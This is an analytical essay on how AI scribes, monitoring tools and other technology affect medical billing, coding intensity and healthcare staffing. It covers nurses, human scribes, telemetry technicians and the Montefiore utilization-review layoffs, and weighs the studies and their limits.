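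Companies that sell scribes report much larger effects. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites data from a document published for Suki, a scribe company, on a health system where level 4 visits by returning patients rose 7%, level 5 visits rose 5%, and revenue rose by $1,004 per clinician per month, six times the five-site figure. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, report an 11% rise in doctors' work RVUs at Riverside Health in Virginia, a figure published by Abridge, another scribe company. Vendors choose which customers to write about, and a hospital that installs a scribe to raise its income may well get more from it than one that installs it to help tired doctors.

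The institute also estimates that scribes save only about two hours per doctor per year, based on a single paper about Kaiser Permanente doctors. At the five-site rate, a doctor who holds clinic one full day a week would save about 12 hours a year. The institute's conclusion that scribes raise spending without saving much labour therefore depends partly on an unusually low estimate of the time saved.

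Insurers see the effect as large. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, analysed hospital claims for Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers with about 62 million members. Inpatient costs per member rose about 9% between 2023 and 2024, and they attribute about a fifth of the rise to hospitals coding patients as sicker without treating them more. For example, in the hospitals where diagnoses of anaemia after childbirth grew fastest, the share of maternity admissions with that diagnosis rose from 4.0% in 2022 to 12.3% in early 2025, while the share of women who received a blood transfusion rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. One insurer audited an extreme case and found that fewer than 20% of the diagnoses met clinical criteria.

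The audit is good evidence of overbilling at one hospital system, and the analysis is good evidence of more intensive coding. The analysis is much weaker evidence about AI, because it relies on timing and does not identify which hospitals used AI. In the tenth of hospitals where complex coding grew most, the share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% over three years. But more than half of that rise had happened by the end of 2023, and the researchers treat the period up to then as the one before hospitals used much AI. Choosing hospitals because their coding grew fastest also guarantees a steep rise. Most scribe research concerns clinics, whereas these are hospital stays, where coders and their software have more influence on the bill. Transfusions are also an imperfect check, since doctors usually treat milder anaemia with iron.

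The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the claims about AI unsubstantiated and points to an ageing population and changes in the coding system. It accuses insurers of upcoding too, noting that the commission that advises Congress on Medicare linked their upcoding to $40 billion in overpayments. Hospitals and insurers both have money at stake. Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson institute, told Axios in April 2026 that insurers and providers at its workshop agreed coding intensity had risen, but that good data for 2025 were not yet available.

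### Fuller notes or inflated bills

Defenders of the higher bills say doctors used to leave things out. Dai and colleagues write that busy clinicians commonly omit longstanding conditions and understate how complex their decisions were. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* suggests that some doctors billed too little because they feared prosecution for false claims. The Wisconsin researchers found some support for the defenders' view. Professional coders rated how well the billed diagnoses matched the notes for 6,110 visits, and notes written with the scribe averaged 6.87 out of 10, against 5.94 for the others. At UCSF, insurers did not deny adopters' claims more often, though the data end in April 2025, before some insurers tightened their checks.

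The opposite reading is that software that records every word will find something billable in nearly every visit, whether or not it affected the patient's care. A passing mention of an old condition can become a diagnosis on the claim. The anaemia audit shows that hospitals do bill for diagnoses that patients don't meet the criteria for, and AI could make this easier and more common. Nobody has yet compared recordings of visits with the resulting bills, which would be the best way to tell which reading is right. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits of that kind.

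Even when AI scribes make bills more accurate, payers are charged more for the same care, under fees set when doctors wrote less down. Pearson argues in *AI Has the Potential to Lower Healthcare Spending. Will it?* (2026) that savings from AI will reach patients and employers only if insurers cut what they pay. Medicare's efficiency adjustment will not lower fees to reflect the time scribes save, because it exempts ordinary office visits.

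Since October 2025 Cigna has automatically lowered many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one, and Aetna's Medicaid plan in Kentucky has adopted similar reviews. Doctors objected strongly. According to the Peterson institute, several insurers paused, delayed or withdrew such policies, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills to restrict the use of AI to lower claims. Some participants at the institute's workshop preferred to reduce the price of level 4 and 5 visits for practices whose coding suddenly rises.

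A general cut in payment rates would hurt doctors who don't use a scribe, since they would lose income without having gained any from better notes. The Peterson institute expects these doctors to be mostly in small, rural and independent practices. Medicare did something similar when it cut every hospital's rates after hospitals improved their coding in 2007. If doctors expect the same again, they have a reason to buy a scribe even if it saves them no time.

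### Human scribes and visit quotas

UW Health, a health system in Wisconsin, has published the clearest figures on what happened to the human scribes clinics had hired for this work. The number of its clinicians using a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35, and spending on the service fell by $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each clinician who stopped using it. Meanwhile, 556 clinicians had the AI scribe, and UW Health aimed for 800.

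More than twice as many clinicians there now have a scribe of some kind, so cheaper scribing led to much more of it, but people do very little of the extra work. Software can draft the whole note and the clinician checks it, which leaves no task for the human scribe, much as digital images left none for the film librarian. Afshar and Baumann do not say how many scribes lost their jobs or whether their employer moved them to other clients. But this is a clear case of AI replacing paid workers in healthcare, even though demand for scribing grew strongly.

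Medical assistants are less exposed to job cuts because they also take patients to the examination room, measure blood pressure and give injections. Some used to write parts of notes, and an AI scribe frees that time. None of the studies of visits or time counted medical assistants' jobs.

Human help with notes seems to have raised visits more than AI has. Nate Apathy and colleagues (2024) found that when doctors began sharing their note-writing with scribes or other staff, weekly visits rose 6% and documentation time fell 9%. The time saved is close to that in the five-site study, but the rise in visits is more than three times as large. One likely reason is that human scribes can also fetch results and prepare orders, which frees time that software does not. Another is that they are expensive, so clinics had to fill more appointments to pay for them. AI scribes cost much less, and Doximity,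 an online network for doctors, offers its scribe for free.

None of the five systems in the JAMA study required clinicians to book more patients in exchange for a scribe, and neither did UCSF, so the extra visits so far are voluntary. In the six-system study, clinicians also became more willing to add an urgent patient to their day. A quota would probably produce more visits, and hospitals that are losing money have a reason to set one. Bob Wachter thought UCSF might add one patient to his schedule each day. For a doctor who sees patients five days a week, that would be ten times the increase that Rotenstein and colleagues measured, and the appointment alone would usually take longer than the 16 minutes the scribe saves. The doctor would have to make up the difference by shortening visits or working later.

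## Nurses and patient-monitoring staff

Registered nurses are the largest licensed occupation in American healthcare. Most work with patients in person, on wards that are open around the clock, so time saved by technology is harder to turn into job cuts than in a billing office. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' wage survey shows their numbers grew by 50% between 2000 and 2024, while the population grew by about 20%.

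| May of | Registered nurses employed | Median pay | In 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2,189,670 | $44,840 | about $82,000 |
| 2011 | 2,724,570 | $65,950 | about $92,000 |
| 2024 | 3,282,010 | $93,600 | $93,600 |

Employment in healthcare as a whole has kept growing while employment in the rest of the economy has fallen. *A "Balancing Act" in Which One Sector Did All the Balancing* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that healthcare and social assistance, which includes childcare and help for elderly people at home, added 682,000 jobs in 2025 while the rest of the economy lost more than half a million. A drop of 287,000 in federal employment accounted for about half of that loss. Healthcare alone was adding about 39,000 jobs a month in late 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 notes on healthcare employment*. It added 46,300 that November, including 11,400 in hospitals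 and 24,000 in outpatient services.

Healthcare hiring weakened a year later, with the sector adding about half as many jobs in November 2026 as in previous months (Vaidya, 2026, *Healthcare job growth slows amid sluggish economy*). Total American employment fell by 6,000 that month, and no major industry changed much, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Monthly figures are noisy, and one weak month in a stagnant job market is weak evidence about AI's effect on staffing.

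Federal forecasts for registered nurses have changed from a surplus to a shortage. In 2017 the Health Resources and Services Administration projected a surplus of 293,800 in 2030. In 2022 it projected a shortage of 63,720 for the same year, and in 2024 a shortage of about 208,000, or 6% of the nurses needed, by 2037. The agency's main scenario assumes that hospitals will keep using about as many nurses per patient as they do now, so it doesn't predict how technology will affect staffing. Pay data are only modest evidence of a lasting shortage. Nurses' median pay has risen just 2% more than prices since 2011, though younger, lower-paid nurses replacing retired ones may hide part of the increase.

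Hospitals also don't seem to have become more productive. In *Testimony of Brian J. Miller* (2024), Miller, a hospital doctor at Johns Hopkins University, cited to Congress the Bureau's finding that labour productivity in private community hospitals had been flat or falling since at least 2000. When output per hour doesn't grow, extra patients need extra staff. Growth in nursing jobs is poor evidence that productivity-raising technology creates work, because on this measure there was no productivity gain that could have raised demand.

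### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol explained why an industry like this becomes more expensive and employs a growing share of workers. He and William Bowen were studying the performing arts. A string quartet needs the same four players for the same number of minutes as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, or few people would become musicians. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

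Suppose an economy produces only goods and nursing care, and that each year factory workers produce 2% more per hour while nurses' output per hour stays the same. Competition for workers keeps wages equal in the two industries.

1. After 25 years factory output per hour is 64% higher, and wages have risen by 64% too.
2. A factory's labour cost per item has not changed, because the higher wage buys proportionately more output.
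3. An hour of nursing costs 64% more.
4. If 10 of every 100 workers were nurses at the start, and people go on buying goods and care in the same proportions, about 15 of every 100 are nurses at the end.

Nursing gains workers in this example because its productivity stagnates, whereas the Jevons account attributes job growth to rising productivity. Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025) estimates that health and social care account for close to 14–15% of all jobs. It reports that since the end of 2023 the sector's employment in the United States, Britain and Japan has grown three to four times as fast as overall employment, and attributes this to ageing populations and backlogs. Such growth would also slow productivity growth across the whole economy, even if AI made individual clinics more efficient.

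Miller cites Laurie Bates and Rexford Santerre's 2013 study of the 50 states, which found signs of the cost disease in American healthcare. The example above exaggerates the effect, since nurses' inflation-adjusted pay rose only about 14% between 2000 and 2024. But even a modest wage rise gives hospitals a reason to replace labour with equipment, as they did when Medicare's 1983 payment reform made staff relatively expensive.

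Part of the stagnation may come from how statisticians measure hospital output. The Bureau's index counts hospital stays and outpatient visits, giving more weight to more expensive ones. If a ward saves more of its heart attack patients with the same staff, measured productivity stays the same because the number of stays has not changed. If it saves them by adding nurses, measured productivity falls. Haver Analytics makes a similar point about public health services, whose output has no market price.

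John Romley, Dana Goldman and Neeraj Sood (2015) tried to correct for this using Medicare patients treated between 2002 and 2011. They counted a stay as successful only if the patient survived and avoided an unplanned return to hospital, and they adjusted for how ill patients were on arrival. Productivity then rose by 0.78% a year for heart attacks, 0.62% for heart failure and 1.90% for pneumonia. Growth looked much weaker without these adjustments. Their measure compares results with all of a hospital's costs rather than with staff hours, and it covers only three conditions. Still, the findings suggest that hospitals turned some of their extra staff and equipment into better care, which would look like waste if judged by staffing figures alone.

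### Why nursing hours are hard to cut

Nurses have to be next to the patient for much of their work, such as giving drugs, changing dressings, lifting people and noticing that someone looks worse than an hour ago. A ward also needs a nurse there at all times, even when there is little to do. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week. A nurse who works three 12-hour shifts a week covers 36 of those hours, so each post needs 4.7 nurses, or more than five once the hospital allows for holidays and sickness.

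Paperwork is easier to shorten. Miller cites a time study in which nurses on general medical and surgical wards spent 35.3% of their time on documentation and 19.3% on patient care activities, not counting giving medication and assessing patients. If software cut documentation time by a fifth, each nurse would gain about 50 minutes in a 12-hour shift. A ward with six nurses would gain about five hours, less than half a shift, so it could cut a post only by giving the remaining nurses more patients.

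California law limits how far a hospital can cut nursing staff when technology raises productivity. Under a law passed in 1999 and enforced from 2004, a nurse may have at most five patients on a general medical or surgical ward, four on a ward with continuous heart monitoring, and two in intensive care. Each patient therefore gets at least 4.8 hours of nursing a day on a general ward (24 ÷ 5) and at least 12 in intensive care.

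The rule turns the hours calculation into simple multiplication:

minimum nursing hours = days patients spend on the ward × 4.8

The required minimum number of nurses does not depend on output per nurse. If a hospital already at the minimum buys software that saves nurses time, it cannot employ fewer nurses unless patients go home sooner. Nurses can spend the saved time with patients or leave on schedule. A hospital that staffs above the minimum can still cut down to it, and hospitals may fill up to half of the required posts on most wards with licensed vocational nurses, who have less training and lower pay.

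California's minimum-staffing law raised nurse staffing. Andrew Cook, Martin Gaynor and colleagues (2012) compared hospitals that had been far below the new minimum with those that already met it, and found that the hospitals below it greatly reduced the number of patients per nurse. They found no clear improvement in the two measures of patient safety they examined. Linda Aiken and colleagues (2010) found that surgical patients were less likely to die in hospitals where nurses had fewer patients, and estimated that New Jersey and Pennsylvania would have had fewer deaths with California's ratios. Cook and colleagues' study is a better test of the law's effects because it followed the same hospitals through the change, though it covered fewer outcomes.

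Nurses elsewhere have won similar limits by bargaining. About 15,000 nurses in New York City went on strike in January 2026, partly over staffing. According to AJMC (2026), the contract at NewYork-Presbyterian, the last hospital system to settle, included improved and enforceable staffing standards. Such standards cover nurses with assigned patients, but not nurses who work in offices or technicians who watch monitors.

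### Electronic records and nurse hours

The last technology that hospitals expected to save nurses a great deal of time was electronic records. Michael Furukawa, T. S. Raghu and Benjamin Shao (2010) followed 326 general hospitals in California from 1998 to 2007, using the hospitals' financial reports to the state. They sorted record systems into three stages. Hospitals at the first stage had connected their laboratory, pharmacy and radiology systems. At the second, nurses recorded their notes and the drugs they gave on a computer. At the third, doctors ordered tests and drugs electronically, and software advised them.

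The researchers compared each hospital with itself before and after it reached a new stage. Hospitals that reached the second stage then used 15% to 26% more registered nurse hours per patient day on medical and surgical wards, and their costs per patient rose by 6% to 10%. The researchers had expected shorter stays and less need for nurses, but found neither. If the number of patients stayed the same, output per registered nurse hour would have fallen by 13% to 21%.

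The third stage was associated with death rates 3% to 4% lower for some conditions, though the researchers also found more complications for some conditions. Some of the extra cost may therefore have paid for better care, which counts of stays and visits don't measure.

The software itself may not have required a fifth more nursing, because California's minimum ratios took effect in the middle of the period. The ratios forced some hospitals to hire many nurses and others to hire none, so adjusting for the year does not remove their effect. If the hospitals that had to hire also bought nursing software around the same time, their hiring would look like an effect of the software. Having more money might also have led some hospitals both to buy electronic records and to hire nurses. The results are fairly strong evidence that early electronic records did not let hospitals run with fewer nurses,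 and weaker evidence that records created nursing jobs. They also describe systems from before 2008, which often added typing.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has an ageing population and too few care workers, and its government has subsidised robots for nursing homes. Some are sensors that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed at night, and others help carers lift residents or help residents walk. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka, 2021) analysed a 2017 survey of 860 homes, just over a quarter of which had adopted robots.

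Homes with robots had about 3% to 8% more staff than similar homes without them. That comparison cannot show the robots' effect, because a growing home may buy equipment and hire people at the same time. The researchers therefore used differences in robot subsidies between prefectures, Japan's regional governments. A subsidy gives a home a reason to buy robots that is unrelated to its own plans. If subsidies affect staffing only through robots, the difference in staffing between prefectures with more and less generous subsidies shows the robots' effect.

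Robots increased employment on this test too. The gain was among care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, who are often part-time. Homes with robots also found it easier to keep staff. Regular nurses' monthly pay fell, which the researchers took as a sign that the job had become less burdensome, perhaps with fewer night shifts.

The assumption about subsidies is the weak point, because a prefecture with a severe shortage of carers might subsidise robots and also help homes recruit, which would affect staffing directly. The survey also covers homes at only one point in time, so it cannot show whether staff numbers rose after the robots arrived. Having more part-time workers does not necessarily mean more hours of work.

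Japanese rules explain part of the result. Nursing homes must employ at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents, and the government sets their fees, so homes had little room to replace staff with sensors. In 2024 the government lowered the minimum by 10% for some private care homes that use monitoring technology and can show that care has not suffered. Those homes can now employ fewer staff when the technology saves time. Comparing staffing before and after the change would test whether the technology replaces staff, which the 2017 survey could not do.

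### Watching patients from another room

American hospitals have recently tried virtual nursing, in which an experienced nurse, often in another building, appears on a screen in the patient's room. The virtual nurse asks admission questions, explains discharge instructions and may check on several wards during a shift, while a nurse on the ward does the hands-on work.

Virtual nursing moves work off the ward but does not in itself reduce the total hours nurses work. If a ward admits and discharges seven patients a day and the paperwork for each takes an hour, a virtual nurse who takes over the paperwork frees seven hours on the ward but works seven hours elsewhere. The hospital gains if the virtual nurse works faster without interruptions, covers enough wards to avoid idle time, or would otherwise have quit because they could no longer lift patients with a bad back.

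K. Jane Muir and colleagues (2024) surveyed 880 hospital nurses in ten states who worked alongside virtual nurses. About 57% said virtual nursing had not reduced their workload, including 10% who said it had increased it. About half thought it improved the quality of care, but only 11% thought it did so to a great extent. The nurses were judging their own workload, and the AI scribe studies show that such impressions can differ widely from computer logs. Still, if virtual nursing had saved bedside nurses much time, most of them would probably have noticed.

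Hospitals often advertise lower turnover as a benefit of these programmes. NSI Nursing Solutions, a recruitment company that surveys hospitals every year, puts the average cost of replacing a nurse at about $61,000. On a unit of 100 nurses, two fewer departures a year would save about $122,000, which is more than the median nurse's annual pay. But most published results compare a unit before and after it started the programme. NSI's surveys show that national turnover among hospital nurses fell from 27.1% in 2021 to 18.4% in 2023, as the worst of the pandemic passed. A unit that followed this trend after starting a pilot in 2021 would have seen turnover drop by about a third even if the pilot had no effect.

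The clearest reduction in staff hours comes from monitoring confused patients who might fall. Hospitals used to pay a sitter, usually a nursing assistant, to stay in the room. With cameras, one technician can watch about a dozen patients and speak to them through a loudspeaker. Adela Greeley and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research and found moderately strong evidence that hospitals with video monitoring used fewer sitters without more falls. If one technician replaces 12 sitters, the hours per patient fall by 92%, and the hospital would have to watch 12 times as many patients to keep total hours level. It will probably watch more patients, but not 12 times as many, since monitoring is cheap enough to use for some who would never have had a sitter.

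Monitoring software can also create work for nurses. Gabriel Escobar and colleagues (2020) studied a system at 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California that estimates every hour how likely each ward patient is to deteriorate. Nurses at a remote centre review its alerts and call the ward, where a rapid response team examines the patient. Among patients whose scores reached the alert threshold, the 30-day death rate was 16% lower, after adjustment, at hospitals that had switched the system on. Kaiser introduced it hospital by hospital without randomising, so other improvements may account for part of the difference. The system probably saves lives, but it raises nursing hours per stay and so lowers measured productivity.

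Bedside nurses give less favourable accounts of the newer tools. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry, opens with a fictional nurse based on several real nurses' experiences. In one night she uses at least eight kinds of AI, answers alerts from a virtual nurse whose name she never learns, and corrects summaries written by software. This example cannot show how common such nights are, but radiologists also describe the hidden work of correcting drafts. *Nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (Johnson, 2026) reports complaints from Kaiser Permanente nurses that AI and surveillance technology press them to put speed ahead of compassion. Where that happens, the employer is taking the productivity gain in the form of faster work.

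### Twelve nurses in the Bronx

Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, laid off 12 registered nurses in July 2026. They worked in utilization review, where they read patients' charts and showed insurers that the care was medically necessary so that the hospital would get paid. They also reviewed denials. None of them provided bedside care, so staffing ratios did not protect their jobs.

When nurses returned to work in February after the strike, they had to use a tool from Datavant, a health data company, to send patient records to insurers. Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026) reports that they thought the tool was a temporary way to clear cases that had piled up during the strike. After the backlog cleared, managers told them to keep using it. Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026) reports that the hospital sent them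 layoff letters on 28 May with 45 days' notice, ending on 12 July.

The nurses' union, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), says that AI replaced them and that the layoffs broke the contract won in the strike. According to the labour journalist Sarah Hughes (2026), in *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI*, the contract requires Montefiore to meet the union if "artificial intelligence technology causes a diminishment" in staffing. The union has filed a grievance, saying that no such meeting took place. In NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), Marilyn Shuler, who had worked at Montefiore for 39 years, listed the nurses' demands that the hospital cancel the layoffs, leave the last check of each case to a licensed nurse, treat AI as an aid to its staff, and consult the department's nurses.

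Montefiore calls the union's account "inaccurate and misleading". A spokesperson described the software as a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process" and, according to Truthdig, did not address whether it uses AI. Ajita Mathew, a Montefiore nurse, told the Bronx Times that managers had said Datavant was not AI. Hughes instead reports the hospital's position as being that it does not know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the clause may not apply. If the hospital does not know, it can hardly be sure that the technology isn't AI, and Datavant calls itself an AI platform on its website.

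The argument matters beyond Montefiore because the clause applies only when AI is the cause. A hospital could outsource a department to a company that automates most of the work and still say it had bought a service. Hospitals eliminated jobs in much the same way when they sent dictation to transcription companies. A clause covering any staff cuts due to outsourcing or new technology would avoid the question of what counts as AI.

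It is unclear how much of the nurses' work the software does. Managers told Mathew that "someone is going to be clicking the needed clinicals from the patient's chart" and sending them to the insurer, but did not say whether that would be a nurse or a machine. Selecting and sending documents is routine, but persuading an insurer that has refused to pay is harder, and Shuler said that most of the department's cases were complex. Someone at Datavant or among Montefiore's remaining staff and doctors still has to handle those disputes, or the hospital gives up the money.

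That gives Montefiore a financial reason to care about the result. If a nurse costs $150,000 a year with benefits, the layoffs save $1.8 million a year before Datavant's fee. For a hospital system with $3 billion of inpatient revenue, a rise in insurers' final refusals equal to 0.06% of that revenue would cancel out the saving. Hospitals have kept hiring coders because good coding brings in money, and they ought to keep utilization review nurses for the same reason if the nurses win as many disputes as they believe. Comparing denial rates before and after July 2026 would show whether they do.

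### Telemetry technicians in Ohio

Mercy Health-Springfield Regional Medical Center in Ohio is cutting dozens of telemetry technicians, according to *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI* (Wilkins, November 2026). Telemetry continuously transmits a patient's heart rhythm to a screen elsewhere, where the technicians watch it and warn nurses when it changes.

The hospital's own job advertisement, Mercy Health's *Telemetry Tech*, also lists documenting patient data, fetching supplies from other departments, taking specimens to the laboratory, picking up blood and doing clerical work for the ward. Technicians must pass a test in reading heart tracings within three attempts to keep the job, but previous training in this skill is only preferred.

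Patient monitoring, like bedside nursing, continues day and night, so staffing one seat takes about 4.2 full-time technicians at 40 hours a week, or nearly five with holidays and sickness. If "dozens" means 24 to 36 full-time workers, the hospital is removing about five to seven seats. Most rhythms are normal most of the time, so technicians mostly wait for an abnormal one, which makes the work attractive to automate.

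Mercy Health describes the change as bringing "critical information closer to the bedside" by sending live data directly to caregivers. Wilkins's article calls the new system AI, but the hospital's quoted statements mention only monitoring technology. Heart monitors have sounded automatic alarms for decades, so the hospital may need little new software to send alarms to nurses without a technician in between. The technicians' union, SEIU District 1199, said it was meeting managers to "determine next steps" for the affected workers. A member of the public who had spoken to several nurses at the hospital expected the change to give nurses more work.

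That fear is plausible because technicians filter alarms. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, over 31 days. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, and nearly 89% of the heart rhythm alarms they checked were false. Daniel Cantillon and colleagues (2016) found that technicians at the Cleveland Clinic's central monitoring unit sent about 410,000 notifications to 61 nursing units in 13 months, or about 17 a day for each unit. The two figures are not directly comparable because intensive care patients set off more alarms than ward patients, but the gap suggests that nurses may hear many more alarms if nothing replaces the technicians' filtering.

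Better software could do the filtering, and direct alerts would avoid the delay when a technician cannot reach the nurse by phone. But nurses would still have to stop what they are doing to check each alert. They would also take on the supplies, specimens and clerical work unless the hospital gives those tasks to aides. Ohio has no law like California's limiting the number of patients per nurse, so Mercy Health is not required to reduce that number to offset the extra work.

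Other hospitals have used technology without removing the technicians. The Cleveland Clinic gave nurses software that lets them interpret heart tracings for their four or five patients in about 10 minutes, while technicians in the central unit still watch around the clock. Since April 2023, Saint Joseph Hospital, part of the CommonSpirit system, has relied on technicians at a centre in Phoenix, Arizona, whose only job is to look for heart problems. Pooling patients from several hospitals requires fewer technicians on duty than monitoring each hospital separately, particularly at night. This also cuts staff hours, but a trained person still checks the rhythm before anyone interrupts a nurse.

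### The cuts against total hiring

In late 2025, healthcare was adding about 39,000 jobs a month, or 1,300 a day. The Montefiore and Springfield cuts together probably eliminated fewer than 100 jobs, which equals less than two hours of growth at that pace, or a few hours if hiring has since halved.

Montefiore had about 3,500 nurses in NYSNA before the strike, so it cut roughly one in 300. If every American hospital cut the same share, about 6,500 nurses would lose their jobs, which is five days of hiring at the 2025 pace. National statistics would not show that loss, nor would they show a hospital leaving such posts empty when people retire, which is a much easier way to cut staff and rarely reaches the newspapers.

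The affected nurses and technicians face different prospects. The Bureau expects about 189,000 openings a year for registered nurses over the decade to 2034, most of them to replace people who leave the occupation. Utilization review nurses can apply for any of these jobs because they are licensed, but many of the jobs are on wards, and a nurse who moved to an office after decades of lifting patients may not be able to go back. In its letter, Montefiore promised to look for other suitable positions under the union contract. Telemetry technicians have no nursing licence, and if other hospitals in the region also send heart data straight to nurses, few employers there will need the skill that the test certifies.
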